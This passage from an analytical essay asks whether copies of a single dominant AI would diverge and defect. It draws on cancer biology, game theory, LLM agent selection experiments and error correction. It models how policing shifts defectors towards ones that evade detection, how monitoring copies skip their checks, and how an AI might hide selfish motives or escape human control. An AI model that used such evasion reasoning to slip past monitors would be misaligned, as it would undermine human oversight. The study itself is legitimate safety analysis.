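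**Memories and instructions.** A copy's behaviour can change without any change to its weights when it keeps notes, stores useful procedures or receives new instructions. A duplicate inherits these if the system copies the files along with the program. Such differences would probably be the most common, since almost any copy that works on a long project needs some record of what it has done. They are also the easiest to remove, because deleting a file of notes is far easier than finding a habit spread across billions of weights.

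Notes can also pass between copies that are already running. Biologists call this horizontal transmission, as opposed to vertical transmission from parent to offspring. *The Selfish Machine* gives frequent sharing across lineages as a reason to expect natural selection to have less effect, because sharing mixes the lines of descent. If every copy adopts every useful trick, the lineages stay alike and none gains a lasting advantage, as happened with the theorem prover in Berglas's example.

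But sharing may also help a bad habit to spread. A note whose content leads copies to pass it on can multiply even if the system never duplicates the copies themselves. The formula then applies to the population of notes, and s is a note's advantage in being passed on. Boudry and Friederich make a similar point about human culture. They find it useful to think of rituals, fads and superstitions as "selfish" when people imitate them without much thought, but less useful once people examine their traditions and change them on purpose. An AI whose copies checked every note before acting on it would be closer to the second case.

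**Redesign.** The AI might replace some of its copies with a new design, and everything built from that design would inherit the changes. This would happen much less often than note-taking, but each change could be far larger. It would also be deliberate, whereas biological mutations occur whether or not they are useful. Yudkowsky draws a comparison with corporations, whose complicated features come mostly from human intelligence, with bankruptcy adding only a little selection. Similarly, a successor's abilities would come mostly from the AI's engineering, and competition between designs would play a small part. But a redesign could also have effects that the AI didn't foresee. It could introduce an unwanted tendency into a million copies on the same day, without the tendency having to spread from a single copy.

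Separate training and memories thus supply much more variation than damaged files do, and exact copying preserves it. The system could remove this variation by returning to an earlier state. The researcher Carl Shulman discussed this for emulations, which are human minds running as software. He writes that copies of a saved emulation would at first share its motives and loyalties. Its owners could assess the copies' loyalty through psychological tests, staged situations and direct inspection of their software. If experience later made the copies diverge, the owners could delete them and start again from the saved version.

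The system needs to restart its copies from a saved version only often enough to keep a defector's descendants rare. If it restarted the whole population every ten rounds, a single defector in a billion with a 100% advantage would have multiplied to about one in a million before the restart ended its line. If the advantage were 1%, restarting every hundred rounds would stop the line at about three in a billion. Each restart would also erase whatever the copies had learned since the last one, unless the system saved some of it. Anything it saved could carry a defector's habits into the next population, so the AI would have to choose between keeping what its copies learn and fully removing those habits.

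### Breeding and blind selection

The AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks argued that competition between companies and between nations would subject AIs to natural selection and make them selfish and power-seeking. He relied on the biologist Richard Lewontin's three conditions for natural selection, which are variation, inheritance and unequal reproduction. In reply, Boudry and Friederich argue that whether selfishness spreads depends on who controls reproduction. Copies of one AI could therefore meet all three conditions without the selfish ones spreading.

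Dog breeding also meets these conditions. Dogs vary in temperament, puppies tend to take after their parents, and breeders decide which dogs breed. But many breeds have become gentle and obedient, because people killed aggressive dogs or kept them from reproducing. The philosophers call evolution under this kind of control domestication, and contrast it with blind selection, in which nobody chooses and whatever is best at surviving and reproducing spreads. Domesticated animals that escape and breed on their own become feral, and blind selection resumes. The philosophers agree with Hendrycks that AIs competing in the wild for computing power and money would be a grave danger.

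Domesticated AIs aren't necessarily safe. Boudry and Friederich point out that people have bred some dogs to fight, and that an army could do the same with AIs. A singleton could also breed its copies for loyalty to its own goals, whatever those goals meant for humans.

They also considered AIs that had escaped human control. They argue that an intelligent AI that understood its own situation could plan its evolution by explicit criteria, choosing which features to develop, keep or remove, and they ask why a superintelligent AI would submit to anything as clumsy as blind selection. By their criterion, a singleton that decides what its scheduler copies would be breeding its own population.

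The AI may be unable to avoid blind selection even though it wants to, just as a body can develop a tumour that does it no good. The comparison with dog breeding is also incomplete, because a singleton's breeders belong to the population they breed. The copy that runs the scheduler has its own history and may have picked up bad habits. If it begins to favour copies that think like it, it can change the standard by which the system selects all the others, including the next scheduler.

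Breeders can also select for traits they never intended to select for. Darwin called this unconscious selection and discussed it alongside deliberate breeding at the start of *On the Origin of Species*. Boudry and Friederich describe it as a stage between deliberate breeding and natural selection. The scheduler that rewards urgent reports is an example, since it is meant to reward usefulness. If urgency and usefulness mostly coincide, the scheduler works roughly as intended, with some waste, but where they diverge, copies that exaggerate urgency gain an unintended advantage.

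Boudry and Friederich discuss a related objection, that an AI might hide its selfish motives from its breeders. They reply that this is close to circular, since an AI that hides selfish motives must already have them. For selection to be the cause, they say, the AIs would have to become a little more selfish and deceptive over many generations without the designers effectively selecting against it. The charge of circularity doesn't apply to the copy that sincerely overestimates the urgency of its work, because that copy has no selfish motive to hide. The point about selection over many generations applies fully, because a singleton could compare the reports with the results and would have many rounds to notice that its most numerous copies weren't its most useful ones.

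The biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels have since criticised the comparison with domestication. They draw a similar distinction between "breeder" scenarios, in which people set the selection criteria and control reproduction, and "ecosystem" scenarios, in which the criteria emerge by themselves. Boudry's *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?* discusses one of their ecosystem examples, Tierra, a computer world in which small programs copy themselves and compete for memory and processing time. Parasites, deception and arms races appeared there without anyone programming them in.

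They also think that some current methods, such as the Darwin Gödel Machine, are moving towards an ecosystem. This system picks a coding agent from an archive, has a language model write a changed version of it, and tests the new version. Boudry disagrees, because humans chose the coding tests that largely determine which agents have offspring. He regards this as breeding, however much of the work the machine does itself. A singleton that used the same method would also be breeding, as long as it kept control of the tests.

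One objection from critics is that people have bred animals and plants for traits that hardly affect how easy they are to control, such as fur colour or the taste of milk. But AI developers select for intelligence, and we can control animals because we are more intelligent than they are. Boudry answers that chess programs have far surpassed human players without becoming harder to control. This is weak evidence about agents that run power stations and start other agents, since a chess program can only choose moves. But the objection is weaker for a singleton than for humans, because a singleton can keep its overseers from falling behind the copies they oversee by giving both the same improvements.

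Another objection, from Müller, Steels and Szathmáry, is that when anyone can copy and modify an AI, the result looks more like ecology than farming. Boudry replies that most crops and dog breeds also came from thousands of independent breeders, and that breeders' different preferences make it less likely that everything will evolve in one direction.

If a singleton let each of a million copies decide which others to duplicate, it would have a million breeders, but they would be much more alike than medieval farmers were. They would largely share the same goals and probably the same blind spots. If one copy mistook confident reports for good work, most of the others might too, and selection would then favor confident reports across the whole population. The singleton would lack the protection that Boudry sees in a diversity of breeders, even though each copy was sincerely selecting for the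 good of the whole.

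## Whether defectors would spread: cancer, policing and experiments with AI agents

A scheduler that rewards the wrong reports gives some copies an advantage, but the AI can look for those copies and delete them. Premise 3 is that some inherited differences let a member gain at the expense of the whole, and premise 4 is that policing can't contain such members for ever. The amount of policing needed depends on how fast defectors multiply.

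### How much policing is enough

Suppose the AI has filled all its hardware, so that a loyal copy leaves one copy per round on average. A defector leaves 1 + s copies. At the end of each round the AI checks its population. The check exposes each defector with probability d, and the AI deletes the ones it finds. While defectors are rare, their number changes each round by a factor of

(1 + s)(1 − d)

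Defectors dwindle if this factor is below 1 and spread if it is above 1. To contain them, the AI has to remove more than s / (1 + s) of them per round. That threshold is about 1% for defectors that leave 1% more copies than loyal members, a third for those that leave 50% more, half for those that leave twice as many, and 90% for those that leave ten times as many.

So policing can miss many defectors and still work. If s is 0.5 and d is 0.5, the factor is 0.75, and any group of defectors loses a quarter of its members per round. Defectors never disappear, because new ones keep arising. If one copy in a billion newly defects each round, their share settles at four in a billion, where losses equal arrivals. In a population of a trillion copies, that is 4,000 defectors at the end of each round. They multiply to 6,000 during the next round, the AI deletes 3,000, and 1,000 loyal copies become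 defectors, bringing the number back to 4,000.

This is more like a steady crime rate than a breakup. One of the 4,000 might still do great damage if it ran the power grid, but defectors aren't on their way to becoming a majority.

Checks also flag some loyal copies by mistake. If they wrongly flag one in a million each round, the AI deletes a million loyal copies along with the 3,000 defectors, so more than 99% of its deletions are mistakes. This might hardly matter if the AI can replace a deleted copy at once, but it would matter if the copies held experience that had taken years to build up.

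The factor has to be below 1 for every kind of defector, not just on average. Duplicates of one defector are nearly identical, so a check that misses one of them may miss them all. Suppose the AI's checks always expose half of the kinds of defector and never expose the other half. The average removal rate for new defectors is still 50%, as before, but the kinds that are never exposed grow by half each round. Starting from a single defector, one of these kinds could make up half of a population of a trillion copies after about 68 rounds. But the similarity of duplicates also helps the AI, because once it has recognised one, it knows what to search for to find the others.

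### Defectors that are harder to catch

Policing shifts the mix of defectors toward those that are harder to detect. Suppose the checks expose some defectors 40% of the time instead of 50%, with the same copying advantage. Their growth factor is then 0.9, which is still below the threshold, but their number settles at ten times the number that newly appear each round, compared with four times for the others. If equal numbers of both kinds appear, the harder-to-detect kind makes up 71% of all defectors.

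A bigger difference can take a line over the threshold. Suppose one new defector in a million is of a kind that the checks expose only 20% of the time. With 1,000 new defectors per round, such a copy appears about once every 1,000 rounds. Its growth factor is 1.2, so its line could make up half the population after about 150 rounds, unless it dies out by chance early on. The average d would then have fallen from 50% to nearly 20%, even though the AI's checks are no worse, because almost all the defectors would be of this kind.

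Defectors may have to give up part of their advantage to hide, for example by taking only a little extra hardware. If a copy's s and d both fall from 0.5 to 0.2, its growth factor is 0.96 and its line still shrinks. Selection favours whatever raises (1 + s)(1 − d) as a whole, so defectors become stealthier only if stealth saves more copies than it loses through slower growth.

Premise 4 assumes that the risk of failure wouldn't keep falling as the AI improved its policing. This could be because selection improves the defectors too. But the AI has a large advantage while defectors are rare. Selection can only preserve tricks that some defector already has, and the example has only 4,000 defectors, most of which the AI deletes within two rounds. The AI can also study each one it catches and build defectors on purpose to test its checks. The premise is most plausible if a hard-to-detect line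 of defectors spreads widely before anyone notices it, or if the policing itself decays.

### Copies that police other copies

Policing could decay because copies do the policing, and checking on others takes time away from a copy's own job. Game theorists study a similar problem with the Donor Game, in which one player can pay a cost c to give another player a larger benefit b. Everyone gains if everyone gives, but each player does better in the short run by keeping the money. One strategy is to give only to players who have a good record of giving. Vallinder and Hughes (2024), in *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents*, cite a standard result that this strategy is stable against free riders if

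qb > c

where q is the probability that the donor knows the other player's record. If a gift is worth twice what it costs, donors have to know the record more than half the time. As with d, detection has to be good enough for the stakes but not perfect.

The strategy is vulnerable to players who give to everyone, including free riders. These players are second-order free riders, because they contribute but leave the punishing to others. As long as nobody cheats, they do exactly as well as the players who check records, so they can become common. Cheats can then return and prosper.

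In a singleton, the second-order free rider would be a copy that does its own work well but skips its checks on other copies. If the scheduler rewards output, such copies may gain a small advantage, and d falls across the whole system even if no copy is disloyal. The AI could prevent this by giving the checks to specialists and judging them by how many planted defectors they find, but it would then depend on those specialists.

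### Cancer as selection inside a body

An animal's cells are also an enormous population of copies, all descended from one fertilised egg. Mutations make some cells differ from their neighbours, and daughter cells inherit the mutations. A cell that keeps dividing when it should stop leaves more descendants than the cells around it, and these can pick up further mutations that help them multiply. A line with the right combination of mutations can invade other tissues and spread through the body as cancer. The body's cells therefore meet all the conditions for natural selection, and selection among them works against the body.

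*Cancer across the tree of life* (Aktipis, Boddy and colleagues, 2015) describes cancer as cheating, meaning that a cell breaks the body's shared rules and gains a reproductive advantage by doing so. The cell doesn't need to intend this, just as an AI copy can cheat by sincerely exaggerating how urgent its work is. The paper distinguishes five ways a cell can cheat: dividing when it should stop, surviving when it should die, neglecting its specialised job, taking more than its share of resources, and damaging the surroundings it shares with other cells.

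Complex multicellular life has evolved independently at least seven times, and the review collects reports of cancer or something like it in all seven branches. Corals, for example, get smooth white tumours that destroy their normal structure, and some mushrooms grow gills on top of the cap instead of underneath. Because the branches evolved separately, finding cheating in all of them strongly supports premise 3. However, many of the growths outside the animal kingdom are fairly harmless and rarely or never spread to distant parts of the organism. Nobody has reported tumours in sponges or comb jellies, though this may be because few people have looked.

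Cancer rates vary enormously among animals, so policing inside bodies ranges from nearly perfect to very poor. In more than 9,000 post-mortem examinations, pathologists found cancer in 2.8% of mammals, 2.2% of reptiles and 1.9% of birds. More than 380 examinations of naked mole rats from laboratory colonies revealed no malignant tumours. In some populations of softshell clams, a lethal cancer of the blood cells affects up to 95% of the clams, mostly in autumn.

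### How bodies hold cancer back

Some of the body's defences are inside the cells. Most cells can divide only a limited number of times, and several separate checks control when they do. If a cell starts dividing out of turn, or its DNA is damaged, these mechanisms can stop it from dividing again or make it kill itself. A copy of an AI could likewise carry a restraint that shuts it down when it exceeds its allotment. But a cell or copy can lose such a restraint, so bodies also have defences outside the cell, such as the immune system, which looks for abnormal cells and destroys them.

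Successful cancers get past both kinds of defence. *The Cheating Cell*, Reese's (2020) review of a book by Aktipis, lists the standard abilities that tumours acquire, including resisting cell death and evading the immune system. This is the fall in d that the model predicts, because easily detected tumour cells die and the others go on dividing. Aktipis and colleagues note that inflammation, which is part of the immune response, often helps tumours grow faster.

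The layout of the body also affects whether defectors spread. The lining of the intestine consists of many small pits, each with a few stem cells that supply its other cells. A mutant stem cell may take over its own pit but have trouble spreading beyond it, which greatly reduces the number of competitors it can displace and slows evolution. Plant cells can't easily travel because they are held in place by fixed walls, which may be one reason why tumours kill plants less often than they kill animals. An AI could use a similar arrangement by dividing its population into small units and letting each unit copy only its own members. A defector that took over its unit then couldn't spread further unless the whole unit was copied.

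Most animals also begin each generation from a single cell. A mutation in a parent's liver or skin doesn't reach the offspring, and all the cells of the new body start out with nearly the same genes, so there is little variation for selection to act on. Slime moulds lack this protection because their bodies form from separate amoebae that crawl together when food runs out. Some of the amoebae become spores, and others form the stalk that holds the spores up. If the amoebae come from different families, some families produce more than their share of the spores and less of the stalk. An AI that starts from one program begins with the same advantage as an animal, but it returns to a single starting point only if it resets its copies.

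A tumour normally dies with its host, so the next tumour has to evolve from scratch. But in dogs, Tasmanian devils and several kinds of shellfish, including softshell clams, living cancer cells pass from one animal to another. The dog tumour has outlived its original host by thousands of years. A line of defecting copies that could move between data centres would be more like this tumour than an ordinary one, because it could keep what it had evolved even after the AI shut down the data centre where it began.

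### Large animals and large populations

Large, long-lived animals do not get proportionally more cancer than small ones, even though they have more cells that could turn cancerous and more time for it to happen. This is called Peto's paradox, after the epidemiologist Richard Peto, who pointed out that people have about 1,000 times as many cells as mice and live about 30 times as long. If cancer risk rose in proportion to both, a person's risk would be 30,000 times a mouse's, but it is nowhere near that. Elephants have about 100 times as many cells as humans, and some whales about 1,000 times as many, again without a proportional increase in cancer.

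Some researchers now deny that there is a paradox. *No evidence for Peto's paradox in terrestrial vertebrates* (Butler, Baker and colleagues, 2025) analysed 263 species of amphibians, reptiles, birds and mammals and found that larger species get more cancer. *Paradoxical indeed* (Compton, Vincze and colleagues, 2025) replied that Peto never claimed that larger species get no more cancer, only that the increase is much smaller than their number of cells would suggest. *Peto's paradox's relevance is off the scale* (Simons, 2025) makes the same point.

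This disagreement doesn't matter much for an AI with a trillion copies, because both sides accept that large animals have evolved better defences. Elephants have about 20 copies of TP53, a gene that suppresses tumours. Butler and colleagues estimate that an Asian elephant has the cancer risk expected of an animal a tenth of its size, such as a tiger. But Compton and colleagues cite studies that found tumours, mostly benign, in about 41% of Asian elephants, and malignant ones in anywhere from 0.4% to 14.6%.

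A population can therefore grow a hundredfold without losing control of its members if its policing improves as it grows. This counts against any version of premise 4 that relies on numbers alone. But elephants evolved their defences over a very long time, as those with poor defences died and left fewer calves. A singleton is the only one of its kind, so nothing selects among singletons for good policing. It would have to design its defences with foresight, or discover their faults by surviving the failures they cause.

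Natural selection also does little to protect old animals from cancer, because an animal that dies of it after raising its young has already passed on its genes. Lynch (2025) points out in *Peto's paradox revisited (revisited, revisited, revisited, and revisited yet again)* that cancer risk within a species rises with both size and age. Taller people, for example, get more cancer than shorter ones. Better defences would also use energy and trade off against other functions of the body, according to *Towards a more robust comparative oncology*, a reanalysis of the evidence on Peto's paradox.

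This gives premise 4 some support, since no animal suppresses defecting cells indefinitely. Opponents can reply that evolution never selected for indefinite suppression, and that a singleton with no competitors could devote far more resources to protection than an animal that has to find food and escape predators. Cancer is better evidence that defectors will keep arising than that they must win. It is weakest as evidence for step 5, the breakup, because a tumour that wins usually destroys the body and itself, whereas defecting copies could go on running their own part of the world.

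### Competition that favours loyalty

Cells in a body mostly cooperate because bodies whose cells cooperated did better than others. Shulman (2010), in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, argued that competition could similarly favour "superorganisms", groups of related emulations whose members are ready to sacrifice themselves for the group's aims.

Such a group would be very productive. It could save the state of an emulation that was rested and working at its best. For each short job, the group could start a copy from this saved state and delete the copy when the job was done. It could also try a thousand ways of teaching a skill on a thousand copies, keep the copy that learned best, and delete the rest. An emulation that cared mainly about its own survival would try to escape this arrangement.

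In an unregulated market, these advantages could decide who survives. Making more emulations would be profitable as long as each earned more than it cost to run, so wages would fall until they barely covered hardware rent. A group with even a modest advantage could then outbid the others for hardware, and self-interested emulations could no longer afford to exist. The loyal group would also be a dangerous enemy in war. If a surprise attack would win but kill 90% of the attacker's population, self-interested individuals would each face a 90% chance of death, while a superorganism would restore its losses from saved copies.

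The argument depends on three conditions. Members have to accept deletion, either because they regard a copy's survival as their own or because they care more about the group's aims. The group has to delete members before experience changes their values. Competition has to be harsh enough for a modest advantage to matter. AI copies might accept deletion more easily than human minds would, since they needn't have our fear of death. But harsh competition could also damage loyalty. Shulman warned that rivals might have to adopt changes that raised productivity at the risk of insanity or altered values.

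He concluded that superorganisms would make a singleton easier to form. Billions of copies of one trusted mind could staff an army, a bureaucracy and a police force, with as many as one officer for every other resident. This directly challenges premise 4, under which a large number of copies is a weakness.

But the competition that rewards loyalty ends when one group has beaten all the others. The resulting singleton has no rival to lose to if defectors become common, while a defector inside it can still outcompete its loyal neighbours. So rivalry between groups could explain why the winner's copies are loyal when it takes over, but it can't keep them loyal afterwards. The AI would have to do that itself, by policing and resetting its copies, or by dividing them into teams and duplicating the teams that achieved most for the whole.

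### An experiment with a market

Several researchers have run selection experiments on groups of AI agents based on large language models (LLMs), the kind of system behind ChatGPT and Claude. In every experiment, the researchers decided what earned points and how success led to more copies, and the agents lacked the kind of common goal that a singleton's copies would start with. The results show how particular rules change a population, but we can't use them to estimate how often a singleton's copies would defect, because the singleton would write the rules.

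Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market*, gave 20 agents the same arithmetic problem in each of 25 rounds, with new five-digit numbers each time. All the agents ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6 and differed only in their system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before its task. Each agent started with 1,000 units of money and earned 100 for any answer. When an agent went bankrupt, the researchers replaced it with a new one, whose prompt they adapted from that of one of the five most profitable agents.

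In one market, a wrong answer cost 500 units, so an agent needed to be right at least four times in five to avoid losing money. Over the 25 rounds, average accuracy rose from 37% to 94%. In the other market, wrong answers cost nothing, but agents paid one unit for every token (a word or piece of a word) they wrote. Average output fell from 309 tokens per problem to 160, and accuracy fell from 37% to 10%. The surviving prompts contained lines such as "You are a silent calculator" and "Silence is mandatory".

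No agent chose to cheat. None of them knew what the market paid for or that they could go bankrupt, and they had no memory and got no feedback. Accuracy collapsed because the model does arithmetic better when it writes out its working, so a rule that punished writing also punished correct answers. If the point of the market was to get correct answers, the agents that skipped their working were defectors in the sense used here, since they gained copies by doing the job badly. This supports premise 3 when the system rewards something other than usefulness. It also shows that the fix can be simple, because the market that fined wrong answers selected for accurate agents.

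The changes might have come from the rewriting rather than from selection. A model that repeatedly rewrites a prompt may tend to make it longer or more careful, regardless of which agents survive. To measure this, Pilgrim and colleagues ran a neutral condition with no money. Each round, they removed two agents at random and replaced them with rewritten versions of randomly chosen ones. Accuracy rose from 38% to 67% and output from 310 to 383 tokens. With only ten runs per condition, neither change was statistically significant, but both suggest that rewriting alone pushes prompts towards fuller working.

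The market may therefore not explain all of the rise to 94%, although accuracy ended significantly higher than in the neutral condition. The collapse to 10% is stronger evidence of selection, because it went against the apparent tendency of the rewriting. The agents' family trees also suggest selection. In eight of the ten runs with a charge for tokens, all 20 final agents descended from a single founder, which never happened in the neutral runs.

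### Large groups and small ones

Willis, Zhao and colleagues (*Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, 2026) tested whether cooperation survives when agents can benefit from one another's restraint. They asked three models, Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and GPT-5.4 Mini, to write strategies for three games. In half of the prompts they asked for strategies that served the group, and in the other half for selfish ones. The models then turned the strategies into computer programs, which played the games.

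In the public goods game, each contribution doubles in value and all players share the proceeds equally, whether or not they contributed. In the collective risk game, everyone receives a benefit if at least half of the group contributes. In the common resource game, players harvest a stock that regrows, and greedy harvesting can destroy it. A player sees only how many others cooperated in the previous round, not which ones.

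The simulated population had 512 users, each with a model and an attitude, either collective or selfish. They played in groups of 4 or of 64. After each generation, every user looked at one other user at random and was more likely to adopt that user's model and attitude if it had earned more. The researchers ran this for 2,000 generations, 100 times for each game and group size. At the end, the collective attitude's share and the group's welfare (from 0% for the worst possible total payoff to 100% for the best) were as follows:

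| Game | Collective share, groups of 4 | Collective share, groups of 64 | Welfare, groups of 4 | Welfare, groups of 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public goods | 40% | 11% | 65% | 4% |
| Collective risk | 18% | 9% | 57% | 23% |
| Common resource | 56% | 19% | 91% | 15% |

Selfish strategies dominated in groups of 64 in every game. Willis and colleagues think that selection between groups probably helped the collective attitude in the public goods and common resource games when groups were small. Groups made up entirely of cooperators earn a lot. If half the population is collective, one in 16 random groups of four consists entirely of cooperators, but almost no random groups of 64 do. Any such help was only partial, because only the common resource game ended with a collective share above about half, the average expected without any selection.

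Players also lose more by cooperating in larger groups. In the public goods game, a player who contributes one unit gets back half a unit in a group of 4 but only about 0.03 in a group of 64. An AI that rewarded small teams for their joint results would be closer to the small-group case, where cooperating is easier to sustain. But the experiment had no policing (d = 0 in the threshold model), because players couldn't identify free riders, let alone punish or remove them. The selfish attitude also came from the researchers' prompts, so the experiment shows how selfishness spreads once it exists, not how it would arise among copies that began with the same goals.

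### Retaliation and punishment

Cooperation did much better when agents could respond to the particular agent that had cheated them. Zúñiga Bolívar (2026) used the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which two players who cooperate get 3 points each, two who defect get 1 each, and a lone defector gets 5 while the other player gets nothing. Four models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4 Mini, wrote aggressive, cooperative and neutral strategies in response to three styles of prompt. The strategies played 1,000-round matches. In simulated populations of 12, strategies that scored higher were more likely to be copied, until only one of the three types remained.

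When the three attitudes started out equally common, each would have taken over in a third of the populations by luck alone. The aggressive attitude took over in only 2% to 27% of them, depending on the model and the prompt. In a long match, the victim of a defection can stop cooperating, which acts as a kind of policing. Given the plainest prompt, GPT-5.4 Mini wrote aggressive strategies that averaged about 1.1 points per round against cooperative ones, while cooperative strategies earned 3 against each other.

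The protection weakened when players made mistakes. When each move had a 10% chance of flipping to its opposite, cooperators sometimes saw accidental defections, and the aggressive attitude took over in 14% to 40% of the populations. When populations started with eight aggressive members out of 12, it took over in 12% to 65% of them without mistakes and 52% to 77% with mistakes, compared with the 67% expected by chance.

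When Zúñiga Bolívar had the models criticise and rewrite their own strategies, aggressive strategies still earned less than cooperative ones, but the gap narrowed in all four models. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, aggressive strategies went from earning 61% as much as cooperative ones to 91%, and the share of balanced populations they took over rose from 2% to 23%. If the same happened in a singleton, an improvement shared with every copy would raise s for the defectors as well as d for the police.

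Vallinder and Hughes had earlier let agents spend resources to punish one another. In their version of the Donor Game, 12 agents started with 10 units each, and recipients got twice what donors gave. The richest half survived into the next generation, and new agents wrote their strategies after reading the survivors' advice. The researchers ran the game five times for each model, with ten generations per run. Donations in the first generation seemed to decide the outcome for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Cooperation developed in the three runs that began with average donations of 50% or more, and failed in the two that began at 44% and 47%.

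In a second version, a donor could punish a recipient by spending some of its own units to destroy twice as many of the recipient's. Groups of Claude 3.5 Sonnet agents ended up richer with this option, although they punished in only 0.06% of encounters. Gemini 1.5 Flash agents punished in 14% of encounters and ended up much poorer than without the option. A singleton with overzealous police could weaken itself in the same way, even if it had no defectors.

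## Whether a program can be copied without change

Much less policing would be needed if the copies never came to differ. The main reply to premise 2 is that an AI is software, which computers can copy exactly. This reply involves two claims, one about copying fidelity (how exactly a system reproduces a stored program) and one about goal fidelity (how closely the copies keep pursuing the original goals). Copying fidelity is easier to assess because engineers already have copying methods with calculable error rates.

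### Voting among copies

Computers store everything as bits, each a 0 or a 1, and now and then a bit flips by accident. The simplest protection is to keep three copies of a file and regularly compare them bit by bit. Wherever one copy disagrees with the other two, the system changes it to match them. This majority vote goes wrong only if the same bit has flipped in two copies since the last check.

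An AI model with a trillion 16-bit parameters (the numbers that make up its weights) takes up 16 trillion bits, or two terabytes, which fits on an ordinary hard drive. If each bit has a one-in-a-million chance, p, of flipping between checks, a single copy picks up about 16 million errors. With three copies, a majority vote gets a bit wrong only if at least two copies flip it. There are three possible pairs, so the chance is about 3p², or three in a trillion, which leaves about 48 wrong bits in the whole file. With five copies the chance is about 10p³, and with seven it is about 35p⁴.

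| Copies | Wrong bits after each check | Average time per wrong bit, with one check a day |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16 million | less than a second |
| 3 | 48 | 30 minutes |
| 5 | 0.00016 | 17 years |
| 7 | 0.0000000006 | 5 million years |
| 9 | 0.000000000000002 | 1.4 trillion years |

Each additional pair of copies cuts the errors by a factor of about 300,000. But the checks have to be frequent, because flipped bits accumulate between them. If the system checked every ten days instead of every day, p would be ten times larger, and each vote among seven copies would leave 10,000 times as many errors.

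### Codes and fingerprints

An error-correcting code needs fewer extra bits than storing everything seven times, because each extra bit protects several bits of the file. In a code that the mathematician Richard Hamming published in 1950, every four data bits, A, B, C and D, get three check bits. The first check bit makes the number of 1s among A, B, D and itself even. The second does the same for A, C and D, and the third for B, C and D. If B later flips, the first and third groups have an odd number of 1s, while the second still has an even number. B is the only bit that belongs to the first and third groups but not the second, so the computer flips it back. The code uses seven bits to store four data bits, where triple storage would use 12.

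Hamming's code fails if two of the seven bits flip, but longer codes can correct many errors at once. The noisy-channel theorem, a result in information theory, implies that under certain assumptions about how errors arise, a fixed percentage of extra storage can make the chance of error in long messages as small as anyone wants.

A cryptographic hash detects errors without repairing them. It turns a file of any size into a short fingerprint, often 256 bits long. There are about 10^77 possible 256-bit fingerprints, so changing even one bit of the file almost certainly changes its fingerprint. An AI could check that each new copy's fingerprint matches the original's before running the copy, and replace any copy that failed. If the AI made a trillion faulty copies a day for a billion years, the chance that even one would pass would be less than one in 10^50. The encrypted building instructions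 in Yudkowsky's nanodevice example have a similar effect.

Living cells also correct their copying errors, but much less thoroughly. *Fidelity of DNA replication* (Bębenek and Ziuzia-Graczyk, 2018) reports that proofreading and repair leave about one error in every 100 million to 10 billion letters of DNA. *Selective Inhibition of DNA Polymerase Proofreading* gives figures for a dividing human cell, which copies 12.8 billion letters. The enzymes that copy the DNA make about 120,000 errors, proofreading leaves about 1,280, and repair leaves about one.

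A cell uses energy to correct errors, and greater accuracy takes progressively more. Most microbes average 0.003 to 0.004 mutations each time they copy their genome, but two heat-loving species have error rates five times lower. *Fidelity in Archaeal Information Processing* cites this as support for the idea that evolution balances accuracy against the energy it takes. An AI would strike this balance at a far lower error rate, because keeping two extra copies of a file takes few resources and sharply reduces errors.

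Cells also copy their DNA from the previous generation's copy, so descendants inherit any mutation that escapes repair, and errors accumulate over the generations. A computer can make every copy of a program from the same master file, so an error in one copy isn't passed on to later ones.

### Errors that are not independent

The table assumes that the copies fail independently, so a flip in one doesn't make a flip in the others more likely. If all seven are on drives from the same faulty batch, or in a building that overheats, several may fail together. If a shared fault flips the same one bit in a billion in most of the copies, the vote will get about 16,000 bits wrong, however many copies there are. The system can make shared faults rarer by using different hardware in different places, and a hash would still reveal that the file had changed.

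The checker can also fail. Because it takes the vote and writes the result back to every copy, it can write its own mistake into every copy. To prevent this, the system could run the vote on several machines and never overwrite all the copies at once.

Deliberate changes are harder to guard against, because a defector can choose where to make them. A defector with access to four of the seven copies could alter each in the same way, and the next vote would change the other three to match. The defector would also have to replace the fingerprint, so the AI would want to keep the fingerprint where no single copy could alter it. How well that works depends on the AI's policing, and the calculations for random errors don't apply.

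Error correction preserves whatever the master file contains. If the copy that maintains the archive sincerely believed its own habits were an improvement and saved itself as the new master, the error-correcting codes would protect this version as well as they had protected the original.

### Chips that calculate wrongly

Some chips occasionally give wrong results without any warning, which engineers call silent data corruption. Meta attributed six interruptions to it during 54 days of training Llama 3, and Google estimated that it happened every week or two while Gemini was training. Ma, Pei and colleagues (2025) cite these figures in *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training* and measure the effect on the models. They obtained 15 machines that had failed a cloud company's tests, paired each with a healthy machine, and trained identical models on both.

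The faults distorted each training step by at most about 5% of the size of the correct adjustment. But the distortions added up, and models trained on faulty machines ended up with different weights from those trained on healthy ones, even though their overall error during training was similar. When Ma and colleagues fine-tuned models (trained them further for particular tasks), models from most of the faulty machines performed about as well as those from healthy ones, but a few machines sometimes ruined a model completely.

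Such faults could give an AI's successors, or copies that it trains further, inheritable differences that nobody intended. A hash wouldn't prevent this, because the system would calculate it from the finished file, errors included. *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training* (2026) reports that the faults also get past the error-correcting codes in hardware and can go unnoticed for long periods. It adds that radiation may make them a bigger concern if companies put data centres in space.

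Detection is still imperfect. *TrainSDC* (2026) describes a detector that caught 71% of the faults researchers injected into the training of one small model and 63% in another. It raised only one false alarm in 1,628 fault-free steps but missed more than half of the smallest faults.

An AI willing to use more computing power for the sake of accuracy could repeat its calculations. The healthy machines in Ma and colleagues' experiment gave exactly the same results each time they ran the same calculation, so any difference between two runs would reveal a fault. *AGI and Lock-in* proposes splitting a long computation into parts, running each part on several machines, and passing on the most common result. The amount of repetition has to grow only with the logarithm of the number of operations, so a computation with a trillion operations needs about twice as much repetition per operation as one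 with a million.

### Values that last for millions of years

*AGI and Lock-in*, by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman (first posted in October 2022), argues that these methods could preserve complicated values as well as simple data. Writing preserves too little detail. For example, we can't know what the people who wrote the Bible would have thought about dilemmas that later technology created, because they didn't record enough of their views. But an AI could learn in detail how an institution's founders would settle difficult cases, and people could store that AI and consult it much later. A singleton could store an early version of itself for the same purpose.

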